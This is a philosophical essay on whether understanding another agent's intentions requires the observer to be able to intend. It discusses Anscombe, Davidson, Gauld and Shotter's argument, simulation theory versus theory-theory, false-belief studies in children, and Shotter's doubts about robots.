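# Understanding Another Agent's Intentions: First-Person Agency or Observed Behaviour

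## What it is to intend, and what it is to understand an intention

Understanding another agent's intentions means inferring what they have settled on doing from their actions and the circumstances in which they act. Philosophers have studied this ability through the theory of action and the problem of other minds. Developmental psychologists study when children acquire it, and computer scientists build programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour. They disagree about what the ability requires. Some, including the psychologists Alan Gauld and John Shotter, have argued that only a being that can itself intend can understand others' intentions, because it knows first-hand what intending is. Others think that an observer can build this understanding from regularities in other agents' behaviour.

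A woman walks up to a locked door, tries the handle and pats her pockets. Someone watching her (the observer, where the woman is the target) may be able to predict only her next movement, which is to reach into a pocket or her bag. Long experience of people at doors would be enough for that, even if the observer didn't know what keys are for. An observer who understands more can also identify her goal, the outcome that her movements serve, which is presumably to have the door open. An observer who goes on to attribute an intention to her takes her to have committed herself to getting in, and so expects her to try the back door or ring a neighbour if her pockets are empty. The observer can understand all this without knowing why she wants to get in. She may have left a pan on the stove, be feeding a friend's cat, or be planning to steal the silver. An observer who grasps her reasons knows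 what, from her point of view, counts in favour of going in.

It is possible to recognise a goal without recognising an intention. In *The Priority of Intentional Action*, Yair Levy points out that a sunflower following the sun and a heat-seeking missile both show goal-directed behaviour, though neither is an agent. Levy also collects evidence that children understand goals before they understand intentions. In a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, such as pulling an object apart, and then did what the adult had been trying to do. Twelve-month-olds in a later study by Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello copied only the actions they had seen succeed. Levy concludes that children begin to understand intention somewhere between 12 and 14 months, considerably later than they understand goal-directed action. Imitation may not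 be enough to support this conclusion, because a child who sees a half-separated toy might finish pulling it apart without thinking about what the adult intended. Colle, Mate and colleagues (2007), in *Children’s understanding of intentional vs. non-intentional action*, raise a similar doubt about such studies, suggesting that toddlers may respond differently to intended and unintended behaviour well before they can represent that somebody intended one thing and did another.

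### Intention, desire and mere movement

"Intention" sometimes just means "goal". Philosophers mostly use it to mean a commitment to doing something, a stronger sense that owes much to Michael Bratman. On Bratman's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains it, even a person's strongest desire is not such a commitment. An intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and gives the agent a fixed point from which to reason about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a man who wants clean teeth and believes he must go to the dentist to get them, but who may still do nothing until he intends to go. Once he intends to go, he has a reason to look up the dentist's number, and he cannot sensibly also plan to be abroad on the day he intends to go.

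In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, rather than a separate state. If that is right, an observer who has worked out what the woman at the door wants and how she thinks she can get it has little left to work out about her intention, except which of her wants are guiding her behaviour.

A person can want something, believe that a certain movement would bring it about, and make that movement without acting intentionally. Donald Davidson, who did most to establish the theory that beliefs and desires cause our actions, described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire,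 but he did not loosen his grip intentionally.

Colle and colleagues tested whether children can recognise this kind of difference. They filmed 15 pairs of six-second scenes without showing the actors' faces. In one pair, an actor sweeps the pieces off a chessboard on purpose, and then the same actor reaches out to move a piece and knocks them all down. After each clip, an experimenter asked whether the person had done it on purpose. The 20 three-year-olds were right, on average, about 11.7 of the 15 deliberate actions and only about 3.3 of the 15 accidents. The 20 five-year-olds averaged 13.6 and about 10. The younger children did not reliably tell the two kinds of action apart, and their good score on the deliberate clips means little, since a child who answered "on purpose" every time would have got all of those right. Colle and colleagues also say of their first experiment that we cannot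 tell from a correct answer whether the child inferred a mental state or went by how the movement looked.

### One action under several descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic account of how a single movement can be both intentional and not in *Intention* (1957). In her famous example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has poisoned the source and has told him so. The people in the house lead a murderous state, and the poisoner has calculated that better men will take power if they die. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, where the shadow looks like a face from one spot.

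In Anscombe's example, a man is moving his arm, pumping water, poisoning the household, clicking out a rhythm and casting a shadow, and all of these are true descriptions of what he is doing. She counts his action as intentional under a description if the question "Why?" applies to it, where the question asks for a reason for acting, not a cause or evidence. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps to poison the household, and poisons them to bring better men to power. These answers give the order of means to ends in his action. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life that reprints the passage, imagines him answering the question about the rhythm by saying he didn't realise he was tapping one out. With that reply he refuses the question, so his action is not intentional under that description.

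A film of the man at the pump would show his arm moving, his shadow and the clicking, but not which of these he intended. Knowing what he knows would help, but would not always be enough. Suppose a second man learns of the poison, does not care, and keeps pumping because somebody is paying him to. Anscombe held that "I was only doing my job" is not one of the answers that make an action intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention argues instead that this man poisons the household intentionally, though he does not intend to. On either view, the two men make the same movements and both know what will follow, but they intend different things. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask what each would do if things changed. If the water were clean, the assassin would have no reason to pump, but the hired man would keep going until the cistern was full.

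Anscombe held that agents know their own intentional actions "without observation". Newstead (2006), in *Knowledge by Intention?*, illustrates the idea with a toddler who says, "I am drawing a house." The child knows this because she knows what she means to draw and trusts that she is drawing it. She does not learn it by looking at the paper, where the figure may barely resemble a house. Anscombe modelled this knowledge on the way we know where our limbs are. As Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, her point was that a man knows his knee is bent without relying on a sign such as a tingle.

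She also compared the agent and the observer to a man shopping from a list and a detective who follows him, writing down everything he buys. If the detective's list differs from what is in the basket, the detective should correct his list, but if the shopper's list differs, the mistake is in the shopping. An agent's knowledge of what he is doing is like the shopper's list in that it sets the standard the action has to meet, whereas an observer's knowledge has to match the action.

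Davidson objected that people can act intentionally without knowing that they are doing what they intend. A man presses hard on a stack of paper, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but he is not confident that he is succeeding. If he is, he is making ten copies intentionally, yet he does not know it, with or without observation. Anscombe's defenders answer that if he can check the copies and redo the faint ones, he does know that he is making ten copies, in the sense in which someone halfway over a road knows that she is crossing it. If he can press only once, they say, success would be too much of an accident to count as intentional. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action reports a harder version of the objection, due to John Schwenkler. A man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some of them are broken, though not which. The one he is filling happens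 to be sound. He is in full control of what he does and fills it on purpose, but the most he can say is that he thinks he is filling it.

This last case seems to count against the claim that we know our intentional actions under every description that is intentional. It is compatible with a weaker claim, which Davidson himself accepted, that the agent must know what he is doing under at least one such description, such as moving his arm or working the pump. It also leaves the contrast between shopper and detective in place. Anscombe observed that we can usually see straight off what others are doing. Speaks comments that the way we find out about a thing need not tell us what the thing depends on; physicists detect electrons by blips on an instrument, but electrons do not consist of blips. Similarly, the fact that agents have a special way of knowing their own intentions does not yet show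 that anyone who lacked it would be unable to understand an intention at all.

### Origin, constitution and process

"Does understanding intentions take a being that can itself intend?" combines several questions, and much of the literature is hard to follow until one separates them. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, distinguishes what normal adults do when they interpret one another, how children become able to do it, and what mastery of the mental concepts consists in. Applied to intention, these distinctions give three questions. The question of origin is whether one must have intended things to acquire the concept of intention. The question of constitution is whether one must be able to intend to possess the concept, however one acquired it. The question of process is whether one's own decision-making runs each time one interprets somebody.

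The questions about origin, process and constitution can have different answers. Suppose that Ana could only have learned what intending is by making plans of her own as a child. She now sees her neighbour patting his pockets at his front door. She has watched this many times and knows that he keeps a spare key under a flowerpot, so she concludes that he means to fetch it. She does this without making the decision for him, even in imagination. Here the answer to the origin question is yes and the answer to the process question is no. Now suppose that an injury takes away her ability to form any plan but leaves her memory and reasoning intact. If she still understands that the neighbour has settled on getting in, the answer to the constitution question is also no. Someone who thinks she now uses the words "settled on" without understanding them will answer yes. Both answers are compatible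 with her having learned what intending is by making plans, so the answer to the origin question doesn't determine the answer to the constitution question.

Davies describes the opposite mixture. A person might imagine herself in other people's place whenever she wants a quick guess about what they will do, while her grasp of the concepts she uses in the guess consists in tacit knowledge of a theory. She would then use her own decision-making to make everyday guesses, but it would be no part of having those concepts.

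Evidence about children bears most directly on the origin of the concept of intention, and it is easy to infer too much from it. Levy wants to infer which of two concepts is more basic from which one children acquire first, but concedes that the order alone is not enough, because a concept acquired early may later be rebuilt from one acquired late. Studies of human infants can show how one kind of creature acquires the concept of intention, but they leave open whether a different kind could acquire it in another way.

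Claims about constitution usually rest on argument instead. Robert Gordon, for instance, has argued that to represent something as having a mind is to represent it as another "I", in whose place one could imagine oneself. On his view, a being that could not do this could not think of mental states as mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) suggests, however, that such a being might still use a theory of people's internal states to explain and predict what they do, without conceiving of those states as the states of a subject. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether this being would understand intentions or have only a very good substitute for that understanding.

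### Two accounts of mindreading, and the false-belief test

The best-known rival accounts of mindreading, the attribution of mental states to others, are primarily about the process by which we do it. According to simulation theory, which comes in several versions, we understand others mainly by using our own mental processes to re-create theirs. To guess a chess opponent's next move, I imagine having her position and aims, decide what I would do without acting on it, and attribute that decision to her. I don't need to know how people make decisions. As Alvin Goldman put it in 1989, it is enough that my process is relevantly like hers and that I start it from relevantly similar states.

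Theory-theory is the view that we understand other people by applying a body of general knowledge about how minds work. One principle might be that, other things being equal, a person who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will decide on that action. Theory-theorists say we know such principles tacitly, much as we can judge sentences by the grammar of our own language, though hardly anyone could write down either the principles or the grammar. They disagree over whether children build up this knowledge from evidence, roughly as scientists do, or whether much of it is innate. A being that never intended anything could in principle hold such a theory. It could likewise adopt what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which is to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

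Both camps have appealed to the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A child watches a puppet called Maxi put his chocolate in a box and go out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a cupboard. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Five-year-olds typically point to the box, while children of three to four tend to point to the cupboard, where the chocolate is. In a 1986 follow-up that Levy cites, 6% of three-year-olds could reliably answer questions of this type, compared with 76% of five-year-olds.

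Maxi wants his chocolate and intends to get it. A child who asked "Where would I look?" would say the cupboard. To answer correctly, the child has to work out what Maxi will do based on a belief the child knows is false. Failure is harder to interpret than success. Some psychologists think that three-year-olds have the concept of belief but cannot yet hold back their own knowledge when they answer. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-old infants look longer when a person who did not see an object move searches for it in its new location, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief.

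Success on the Maxi task does not favour either theory, because a child who reasons from a theory and a child who imagines being Maxi will both point to the box. Theory-theorists say that at about four the child moves to a better theory, one that allows for false beliefs. Simulation theorists say that the child's imagination has become flexible enough for her to set aside what she knows, and point out that autistic children, who are typically poor at pretend play, make the same mistake as younger children. Davies judges that each side can give a principled account of the results.

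## The argument that intentions are known from the inside

The claim that only a being capable of intending can understand intentions predates the current debate between simulation theory and theory-theory, which Davies dates to 1986. Gauld and Shotter (1977), in *Human action and its psychological investigation*, contrasted the natural-scientific study of human behaviour with a hermeneutic one, which tries to spell out what people already partly understand about themselves. Shotter (1982), in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Inner Games, and Alternative Realities*, restated the view and cited the book in support.

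Shotter accepted that psychologists can study people from outside, the way an astronomer has to study a star. They can form a theory about what goes on in a person, work out what they should see if the theory is right, and look. But he thought they also have another way, because they already know what it is like to be a human being. They know what it is to act from a belief, to be surprised, and to have an intention and carry it out or fail. He called this knowing "from the inside", and he held that the outside method depends on it.

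The argument from there to the claim about intentions is roughly as follows. The first four premises stay close to Shotter's chapter. The fifth and sixth are a reconstruction, added because the conclusion does not follow without them.

1. People who act know what it is to have an intention, to fulfil it and to fail.
2. They know this by acting, and not by observing themselves or by forming a theory about what goes on in them.
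3. Other competent members of their society can draw the same distinctions in their own experience, since otherwise people could not talk intelligibly to one another.
4. Anyone who studies intentions from outside must already know what to count as an intention, and gets this from what people know by acting.
5. To understand that somebody else intends something is to take her to be in a state of the kind that one knows in this way.
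6. Only a being that can intend can know what kind of state this is.
7. So only a being that can intend can understand another's intentions.

The argument depends mostly on its sixth premise. Someone could accept the first five and still think that acting is merely the easiest way for human beings to find out what an intention is. The sixth premise is also ambiguous. If it is about how a person learns what intending is, it addresses only the question of origin. The conclusion is about constitution, and to reach it Gauld and Shotter need this knowledge to be something a person keeps only as long as they can act. The argument does not address the question of process.

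Shotter's remarks on practical knowledge partly support the constitutive claim. He borrows an example that the philosopher Peter Winch took from Lewis Carroll. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion that follows from premises it has already accepted. The Tortoise asks him to write down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from the others. When he does, it asks for another, and so on for ever. Winch concluded that no list of statements can supply the ability to infer, which people have to learn by doing it. If knowing what an intention is were an ability like this, an injury that took away Ana's power to make plans would also take away her understanding of her neighbour's plans. But some practical knowledge survives the loss of the power to perform. A pianist whose hands have seized up with arthritis still understands what another pianist is doing much better than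 most of the audience does.

Shotter also limited himself by presuming that consciousness cannot emerge from anything not already conscious in some sense, and that nobody can analyse it into non-conscious parts. Given these assumptions, it is natural to think that one can grasp a mental state only from the inside. But he did not argue for them in any detail, so a reader who doubts them still needs a reason to accept the sixth premise.

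### What agents know by acting

Shotter took the distinction between introspection and inner perception from Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist. Someone who introspects attends to her own mental states, while in inner perception she attends to whatever she is acting on and notices her own state only indirectly, as something directing what she does. Shotter uses the example of a tool: a blind man walking with a stick feels the rough ground at its tip rather than the vibration in his palm. Similarly, the woman at the locked door has her mind on her bag, and she notices her intention to get in through where she looks next and her annoyance at finding only a lipstick. Inner perception is close to Anscombe's knowledge without observation.

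The distinction between introspection and inner perception matters because introspection is not very reliable. Shotter repeats the psychologist Julian Jaynes's observation that people remembering a swim tend to see themselves swimming, which they have never observed, and recall little of how the water felt. Attending to oneself can also disrupt what one is doing. A pianist who tried to direct every movement of her fingers would have to stop playing. Such cases would count against Gauld and Shotter's argument if it rested on introspection. They are less of a problem for inner perception, because it happens during the action and doesn't involve diverting attention from it.

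This is also why Shotter thought psychologists do not need models, such as information-processing models, to account for these experiences. A model stands in for something we cannot access directly. Both the psychologist and her readers already know what intending is, so she need only describe how it resembles and differs from related experiences. Someone who has intended to catch a train, and at another time merely hoped to, can recognise the difference as soon as somebody points it out.

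This is plausible if the aim is to describe intentions, but less so if the aim is to explain how they work, as two of Shotter's own examples suggest. People learning to type suddenly noticed that they were doing parts of the work in a new and better way, which they had fallen into without meaning to. People asked to judge which of two weights is heavier answer without being aware of any thinking that led to their judgment. They know what they are doing but not how they do it, and a psychologist with a good model might be able to tell them.

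Shotter would answer that description has to come first. He quotes Brentano's remark that physicists could not have made progress on heat, light and sound if these had not already fallen into obvious groups. But physicists later revised those groups, when they discovered that light and the heat we feel from a fire across the room are the same kind of radiation. If psychology is like physics in this respect, investigators can start from what we know by acting and may later redraw the line between intending and wanting. Sinhababu would already redraw it, because he holds that an intention is a desire paired with a belief.

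### Re-enactment, and Hempel's objection

Philosophers of history had long argued about the same contrast. Wilhelm Dilthey, a German philosopher of the late nineteenth century, held that the study of mental life, history and society requires very different methods from the natural sciences. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, he thought that to understand what people have made and done we must re-experience its meaning in its original context. R. G. Collingwood, the English philosopher and archaeologist, described historical understanding as re-enactment. On his view, a historian who wants to know why Caesar crossed the Rubicon has to think through the situation as Caesar saw it, until she sees for herself why crossing was the thing to do. Dilthey and Collingwood described a procedure, and Jane Heal has since defended something like it for everyday life.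 Gauld and Shotter were concerned with the knowledge people draw on when they follow such a procedure.

Carl Hempel thought that defenders of empathy had mistaken a way of getting ideas for a way of supporting them. A historian who puts herself in Caesar's place may come up with a hypothesis, but its appeal to her imagination does not make it sound. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim 1948) sets out what a sound explanation needs. It must contain general laws, and a description of the event must follow logically from these laws and the circumstances. It must also be testable, and its statements must be true. For example, when someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. Someone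 who had known all this beforehand could have predicted the drop, and Hempel and Oppenheim considered an explanation fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction.

They applied the same standard to people. In the autumn of 1946 the price of cotton in the United States fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended business. Newspapers traced the fall to a large speculator in New Orleans who feared he was holding too much cotton and began to sell, after which smaller speculators panicked and did the same. A reader can easily believe this because she can imagine being frightened for her money. But she could just as easily imagine him selling to pay off a blackmailer, or because he had heard the next harvest would be enormous. To find out why he sold, she would need evidence about what he knew and how people in his position usually behave.

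William Dray, a Canadian philosopher of history, gave what is probably the best reply. He argued that we explain why the speculator sold by showing that selling was reasonable given what the speculator believed and wanted, and that we can do this without bringing the sale under a general law. Hempel answered that a good reason for selling explains the sale only if the speculator was disposed to act on good reasons. To say he was so disposed is to make a general claim about him, which evidence could refute.

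Gauld and Shotter can accept Hempel's objection and keep their main point. Hempel was asking how one justifies the claim that this particular man sold out of fear, while they were asking what it takes to have the idea of selling out of fear at all. A person who tests the hypothesis needs that idea as much as the person who thought of it. Still, Hempel's objection limits what we can know from the inside. Shotter wrote that the facts of mental life are given to us, whereas experimenters select their data to suit a hypothesis. At most, what is given could be the kinds of state that people can be in, and an observer still has to find out which of them a stranger is in.

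Shotter also conceded that the practical knowledge people absorb from their culture can be wrong. He cited Evans-Pritchard's account of the Azande of central Africa, who go on trusting oracles after one fails because they blame the failure on their own improper preparation or an enemy's magic. People brought up with this practice know it from the inside and cannot see how to doubt it.

### Generalising from one's own case

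If I know what an intention is from having intentions, I still need a way to know yours. The traditional answer is an argument from analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* sets out in steps. Another person behaves in a certain way. When I behave like that, a certain mental state is the cause. Her behaviour is similar to mine, so it must have a similar cause, and therefore she is in that state too. According to *Intention, Action and States of Mind*, many legal writers likewise treat an intention as something private that a court has to infer from what the accused did.

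One objection is that my own case is very little evidence for a conclusion about everybody. Theodor Lipps, the German philosopher whose term *Einfühlung* gave English the word "empathy", argued in 1907 that the inference fails for a deeper reason, and Wittgenstein later gave this second objection its best-known form. Suppose that I learned what "intention" means only by having intentions. To think that you have one, I would have to think of something just like mine that I am not aware of in the way I am aware of mine, and my own case has not taught me what that would be. Wittgenstein imagined people who each have a box containing what they call a beetle, and who can look only into their own. The boxes might hold different things, or nothing, and people could go on using the word exactly as before. What they mean by "beetle" when they talk to one another therefore can't depend on what is in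 the box.

Peter Strawson made the related point in 1959 that a word for a mental state must mean the same whether I apply it to myself or to you, even though I do not learn about my own states by watching myself. He concluded that nobody could ascribe such states to herself unless she was prepared to ascribe them to others. Davies adds a requirement that he credits to Christopher Peacocke. Davies's example is the belief that penguins waddle, but the requirement also applies to intention. Suppose the man at Anscombe's pump thinks "I intend to poison them", and a neighbour thinks of him "He intends to poison them". An account of the concept of intention must guarantee that these two thoughts are true or false together. An account that explained the man's thought by what intending is like for him, and the neighbour's by how people behave, would not guarantee this.

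Peacocke offers a way to meet this requirement that still gives one's own case a special place. On his account, when I judge that someone has a certain belief, I commit myself to her being in a state with the same functional role (the same place among the causes of thought and action) as the state I would be in if I had that belief. I do not need to know what the role is. So in judging that you intend to leave, I would take you to be in a state that does in you what intending to leave would do in me. This seems to answer Strawson, but also to weaken Gauld and Shotter's position somewhat. If what you and I share is a state with a certain role, a being that has never been in that state might identify it by describing the role, much as Bratman's account of intention does.

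Davies also considers replacing Peacocke's sameness of role with imagination. Judging that someone has a belief would then mean committing oneself to sharing it when imagining oneself in her place. But people often imagine one another inaccurately, so the judgement could be true even if the imagining gave the wrong result. He leaves open whether an idealised version would do better.

Shotter's own reply suits his view better, because he did not think that anyone learns about intentions from her own case alone. He followed the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that every higher mental function of a child appears first between people and only later inside the child. He also held that remarks such as "I want this" commit the speaker to something rather than report an inner state. The sincerity of "I love you", for example, depends on whether the speaker goes on to honour it. A man who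 claims really to believe that computers are just like people commits himself to greeting them and taking care not to hurt their feelings, and to the extent that he will not do these things, he does not believe it.

"I'm going to fetch the key" fits this account well, since other people can hold the speaker to it. A child who learns to say such things also learns that others will expect her to do what she says, and that she may expect the same of them. She never has to generalise from a private example. But on this account she needs other people to respond to what she does in order to learn what an intention is, whereas the second premise might suggest that acting is enough.

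### States the observer has never been in

People seem to understand many states they have never been in. A doctor who has never been depressed may know very well what a depressed patient will find difficult. Psychologists sometimes call this "cognitive empathy", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the label because "empathy" suggests somehow knowing from the inside how the other person feels.

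Shotter's chapter describes a shaman among the Cuna of Panama who sings to a woman in a difficult labour. His song tells of a quest to restore Muu, the power responsible for forming the foetus, to her rightful place. In the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's account, the woman follows the story and gets well. Shotter thought the song probably could not affect us in this way, because we have not grown up with what it presupposes. Yet Lévi-Strauss had not grown up with it either, and he could explain what the shaman was trying to do.

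Gauld and Shotter can reply that these observers lack a particular experience, not the ability to intend. Lévi-Strauss may never have meant to cure anyone by singing, but he had meant to do other things and had looked for ways to do them. Likewise, most people who understand a poisoner's plan have never plotted to poison anybody. A counterexample would have to be an observer who understood intentions without ever having intended anything, and a human being like that is hard to find.

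Pain may offer the closest comparison, since a few people are born unable to feel it. Suppose one of them becomes a surgeon. She knows which operations hurt most, how long the pain lasts, what patients will do to avoid it and which drugs relieve it. It is still natural to say that she doesn't fully understand pain, because she doesn't know how it feels. If intending is like being in pain, a being that had never intended anything would similarly not fully understand intentions, however well it predicted people's actions.

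Intentions, however, do not seem much like pains. A man can intend for years to retire to the coast while hardly feeling anything about it. He saves up, looks at houses and turns down a job that would keep him in the city. An observer who understood how his intention connected these actions would seem to miss less than the surgeon does. Shotter wrote that we know what it is like to have an intention. But if we know it by inner perception, we notice how the intention directs what we do, and that need not come with any special feeling.

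He might appeal to the Tortoise and argue that an observer that had never committed itself to anything could list the things that committed people do without grasping what commitment is, just as one could write down every rule of logic without being able to infer. But the cases differ, because the observer has to draw inferences itself to work out that the man will turn down the job, so it must have the skill that no list could give it. It does not obviously have to be able to make any plans of its own. The sixth premise may still be true, but neither Shotter's account of practical knowledge nor the comparison with pain establishes it.

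### Understanding between people

Shotter's later work focused less on what goes on inside a person than on how an exchange is understood by the people taking part in it. Shotter (2005), in *Inside processes*, contrasted thinking about a process from outside with thinking from within it as a participant. Shotter (2010) stressed how much we learn without noticing as we fit our movements to our surroundings, so that we know how to go on without planning what to do. Shotter (2017), in *Why being dialogical must come before being logical*, argued that understanding develops step by step as people respond to one another. For example, when two people wash up together, one holds out a plate while the other is already reaching for it with a cloth. Somebody might later say that the first person "intended" to pass the plate. On Shotter's view, this is a judgement made after the event, and we should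 not assume that "intended" names something that was at work inside her.

Shotter applied this to robots. He thought roboticists were working with something like the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 suggestion that an organism might carry a small-scale model of the world in its head and try out possible actions on it. Such a model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide-predictor was made of pulleys and levers, but its movements closely matched the changing level of the sea. Shotter complained that people who build robots this way imitate human activities once it is clear what the activities achieve, and leave out how people arrive at them together.

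Shotter argued that a robot would have to meet at least three conditions to take part in human exchanges. It would have to respond to other people's expectations and raise new ones, so that they could coordinate with it. It would have to be able to act in ways that were unpredictable but suited the situation. And others would have to be able to hold it responsible later for what its earlier words or actions implied. Shotter denied that modelling or pattern matching could meet any of these conditions, because all three rely on movements of feeling. In his view, a robot that merely reproduced the results would be a counterfeit.

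Shotter's comparison with money gives two conflicting standards for judging a robot. A perfect forgery is still a forgery because of where it came from, and Shotter says that two outcomes can be identical in every detectable respect yet differ in their social value. If so, nothing a robot did could show whether it understood us. But he also says that we would call an imitation counterfeit if it failed to honour the commitments implied in its use, and a robot that reliably honoured its commitments would pass that test. He could insist that it would still lack the necessary feelings, but he gives little argument that keeping a commitment depends on them. His worry differs from that of Lynne Rudder Baker, who argues that machines lack a first-person perspective.

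The philosopher Shaun Gallagher's interaction theory has a similar starting point but draws more on developmental psychology. Gallagher rejects the choice between simulation and theory because he thinks both assume that other people's minds are hidden from us and must be re-created or inferred. In most everyday encounters, he argues, we can see what people intend from their movements and the setting. He builds on the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen's descriptions of how young infants and their carers respond to each other's faces, voices and gestures. Later in their first year, infants begin to attend to objects together with other people and to notice what those people do with them. When these abilities are not enough, Gallagher holds, we make sense of people using the many stories we have heard about why people act. *Human agency, reasons, and inter-subjective understanding* challenges the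 same assumption within the theory of action. If actions were just bodily motions with the right mental causes, an observer would have to supply the causes before the motions made sense, and that is not how we experience one another.

We rarely notice ourselves inferring anything when we see that someone is angry or is reaching for a cup, but we can learn little from this about how we recognise these things. Lipps thought that we unconsciously tend to imitate an angry face, and that we seem to see the anger in the face because we are unaware of imitating it. Whether or not he was right, his account fits the experience as well as Gallagher's does.

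We also understand people we are not interacting with. A neighbour at an upstairs window can see that the woman patting her pockets means to get into the house, though the woman has no idea that anyone is there. Gallagher can reply that the neighbour sees this directly too, and that she learned to see it through years of dealing with people. That may well be how humans acquire this ability. But it does not follow that the neighbour is interacting with the woman now, or that a creature with a different history could not learn to see the same thing.

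Some evidence from other primates also suggests that an agent can understand intentions without the kind of dialogue Shotter had in mind. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, 2005) reports that some nonhuman primates understand more about intentional action than researchers used to believe, although they do not engage with others socially and culturally as human children do. This is not a counterexample to Gauld and Shotter's original claim, however, because apes pursue goals of their own and may well form intentions.

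## Simulating another person's reasoning with one's own

According to simulation theory, an observer can predict someone's decision by reusing her own decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, standing outside the Central Café. He wants a beer and believes the café sells it. His decision-making takes this desire and belief and produces a decision to go in, which he acts on.

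Someone watching Frank from across the road doesn't want a beer. To predict what he will do, she pretends to want one and to be standing where he is. She then applies her own decision-making to these pretend states as she would to real ones, and reaches a pretend decision to go into the café. Simulation theorists say that she runs the process "off-line" because her decision, unlike Frank's, does not lead to action. Finally, she drops the pretence and attributes the decision to Frank, concluding that he intends to go in.

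Someone simulating another person's reasoning has to pretend little. Robert Gordon imagines hearing footsteps in his basement and asks himself what to do. As Davies explains, only the sound is pretend. Gordon really believes that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder and that an intruder would be dreadful, and he uses both beliefs in his pretend decision without having to list them.

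Simulation takes effort where the observer and the target differ. If she knows that the café has run out of beer and Frank doesn't, she has to keep this knowledge from affecting the pretend decision. Simulation theorists call this quarantining the knowledge. Sometimes she also has to adjust for character. When we predict an acquaintance's vote, one candidate may seem the obvious choice until we recall things the acquaintance has said and imagine voting as the sort of person who says them.

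Under the encyclopedia's working definition, the pretend decision simulates Frank's only if it resembles his and comes from reusing the same kind of mechanism that produced his. A psychologist with a complete theory of decisions might calculate what Frank will decide and imagine deciding it, but she would be applying a theory rather than reusing that mechanism. An observer who used her own decision-making to imagine choosing a carpet would be reusing it, but she would not be simulating Frank because her decision would not resemble his.

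### From an action back to an intention

So far the process has run forwards, from beliefs and desires to a decision. But an observer often sees an action and wants to know the intention behind it, and she can't run her decision-making in reverse. She has to guess what the target wants and believes, simulate the decision that would follow, and check whether it matches the action she saw. If it doesn't, she guesses again.

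Suppose she sees Frank go into the café and knows nothing else about him. If she pretends to want a beer, she would decide to go in, as he did. But she would make the same decision if she pretended to need the lavatory, to want to be out of the rain, or to have arranged to meet her sister. To choose between these, she has to continue each simulation and compare it with what Frank does next. A man who needed the lavatory would walk past the bar, and a man sheltering from the rain would probably stay near the window. If Frank looks round the tables and then at his watch, he is probably meeting someone.

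Simulation tests the guesses here, but it is not clear that it also supplies them. Many combinations of belief and desire could lead a man to enter a café, and the observer needs a way to pick the few worth testing. She might rely on general knowledge of why people go to cafés, as a theory-theorist would expect. Or she might ask why she would go into one, and then she will think first of her own likely reasons. On the mixed view that Davies describes, simulation only suggests hypotheses and a tacit theory assesses them. Simulation would then have about the same role that Hempel gave empathy.

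Leading simulationists are fairly open about this gap. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) concentrates on prediction, which she calls a strong case for simulation. She lists working back from behaviour as a separate task. In a note to *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (1998), she concedes that simulationists have proposals about how people reach more complex interpretations, but no fully worked-out account.

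Trial and error can still reveal differences that are not visible in the action. An observer who simulates either of the two men at Anscombe's pump reaches a decision to pump. If she then imagines that the water is clean, only the hired man's reasons still lead to that decision. She can therefore find out by simulation which man intends the poisoning, as long as she has already thought of both sets of reasons.

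### Goldman, Gordon and Heal on what the observer needs

Alvin Goldman's version requires the most of the observer, who needs introspection and the concept of belief as well as the ability to reason. Suppose she knows that Tom believes Fido is a dog, and that he also believes all dogs enjoy watching television. She pretends to believe both, and her reasoning produces a pretend belief that Fido enjoys watching television. She then introspects this state, recognises it as a belief, and judges that Tom has that belief. Goldman uses "introspection" to mean a process that responds to the neural properties of a state and classifies it without inference.

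Goldman also thought that if simulation theory is right, we must understand mental concepts mainly from our own case. An observer who simulates another person learns only what state she herself would be in, and she must already be able to say what kind of state that is. His view is close to Gauld and Shotter's, though Shotter would have disliked its reliance on introspection.

If understanding others depends on introspection, one might expect to find creatures that can introspect but cannot understand others, or people who have lost only the ability to understand others. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that nobody has found either. There is also evidence from children, reviewed by Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, which suggests that those who fail the false-belief test about somebody else also fail when asked what they themselves used to believe. Paul Harris, a psychologist who favours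 simulation, replies that recalling a belief one has given up requires setting aside what one now knows, just as simulating somebody else does. This seems a fair reply to Gopnik and Wellman, but it does not answer Carruthers.

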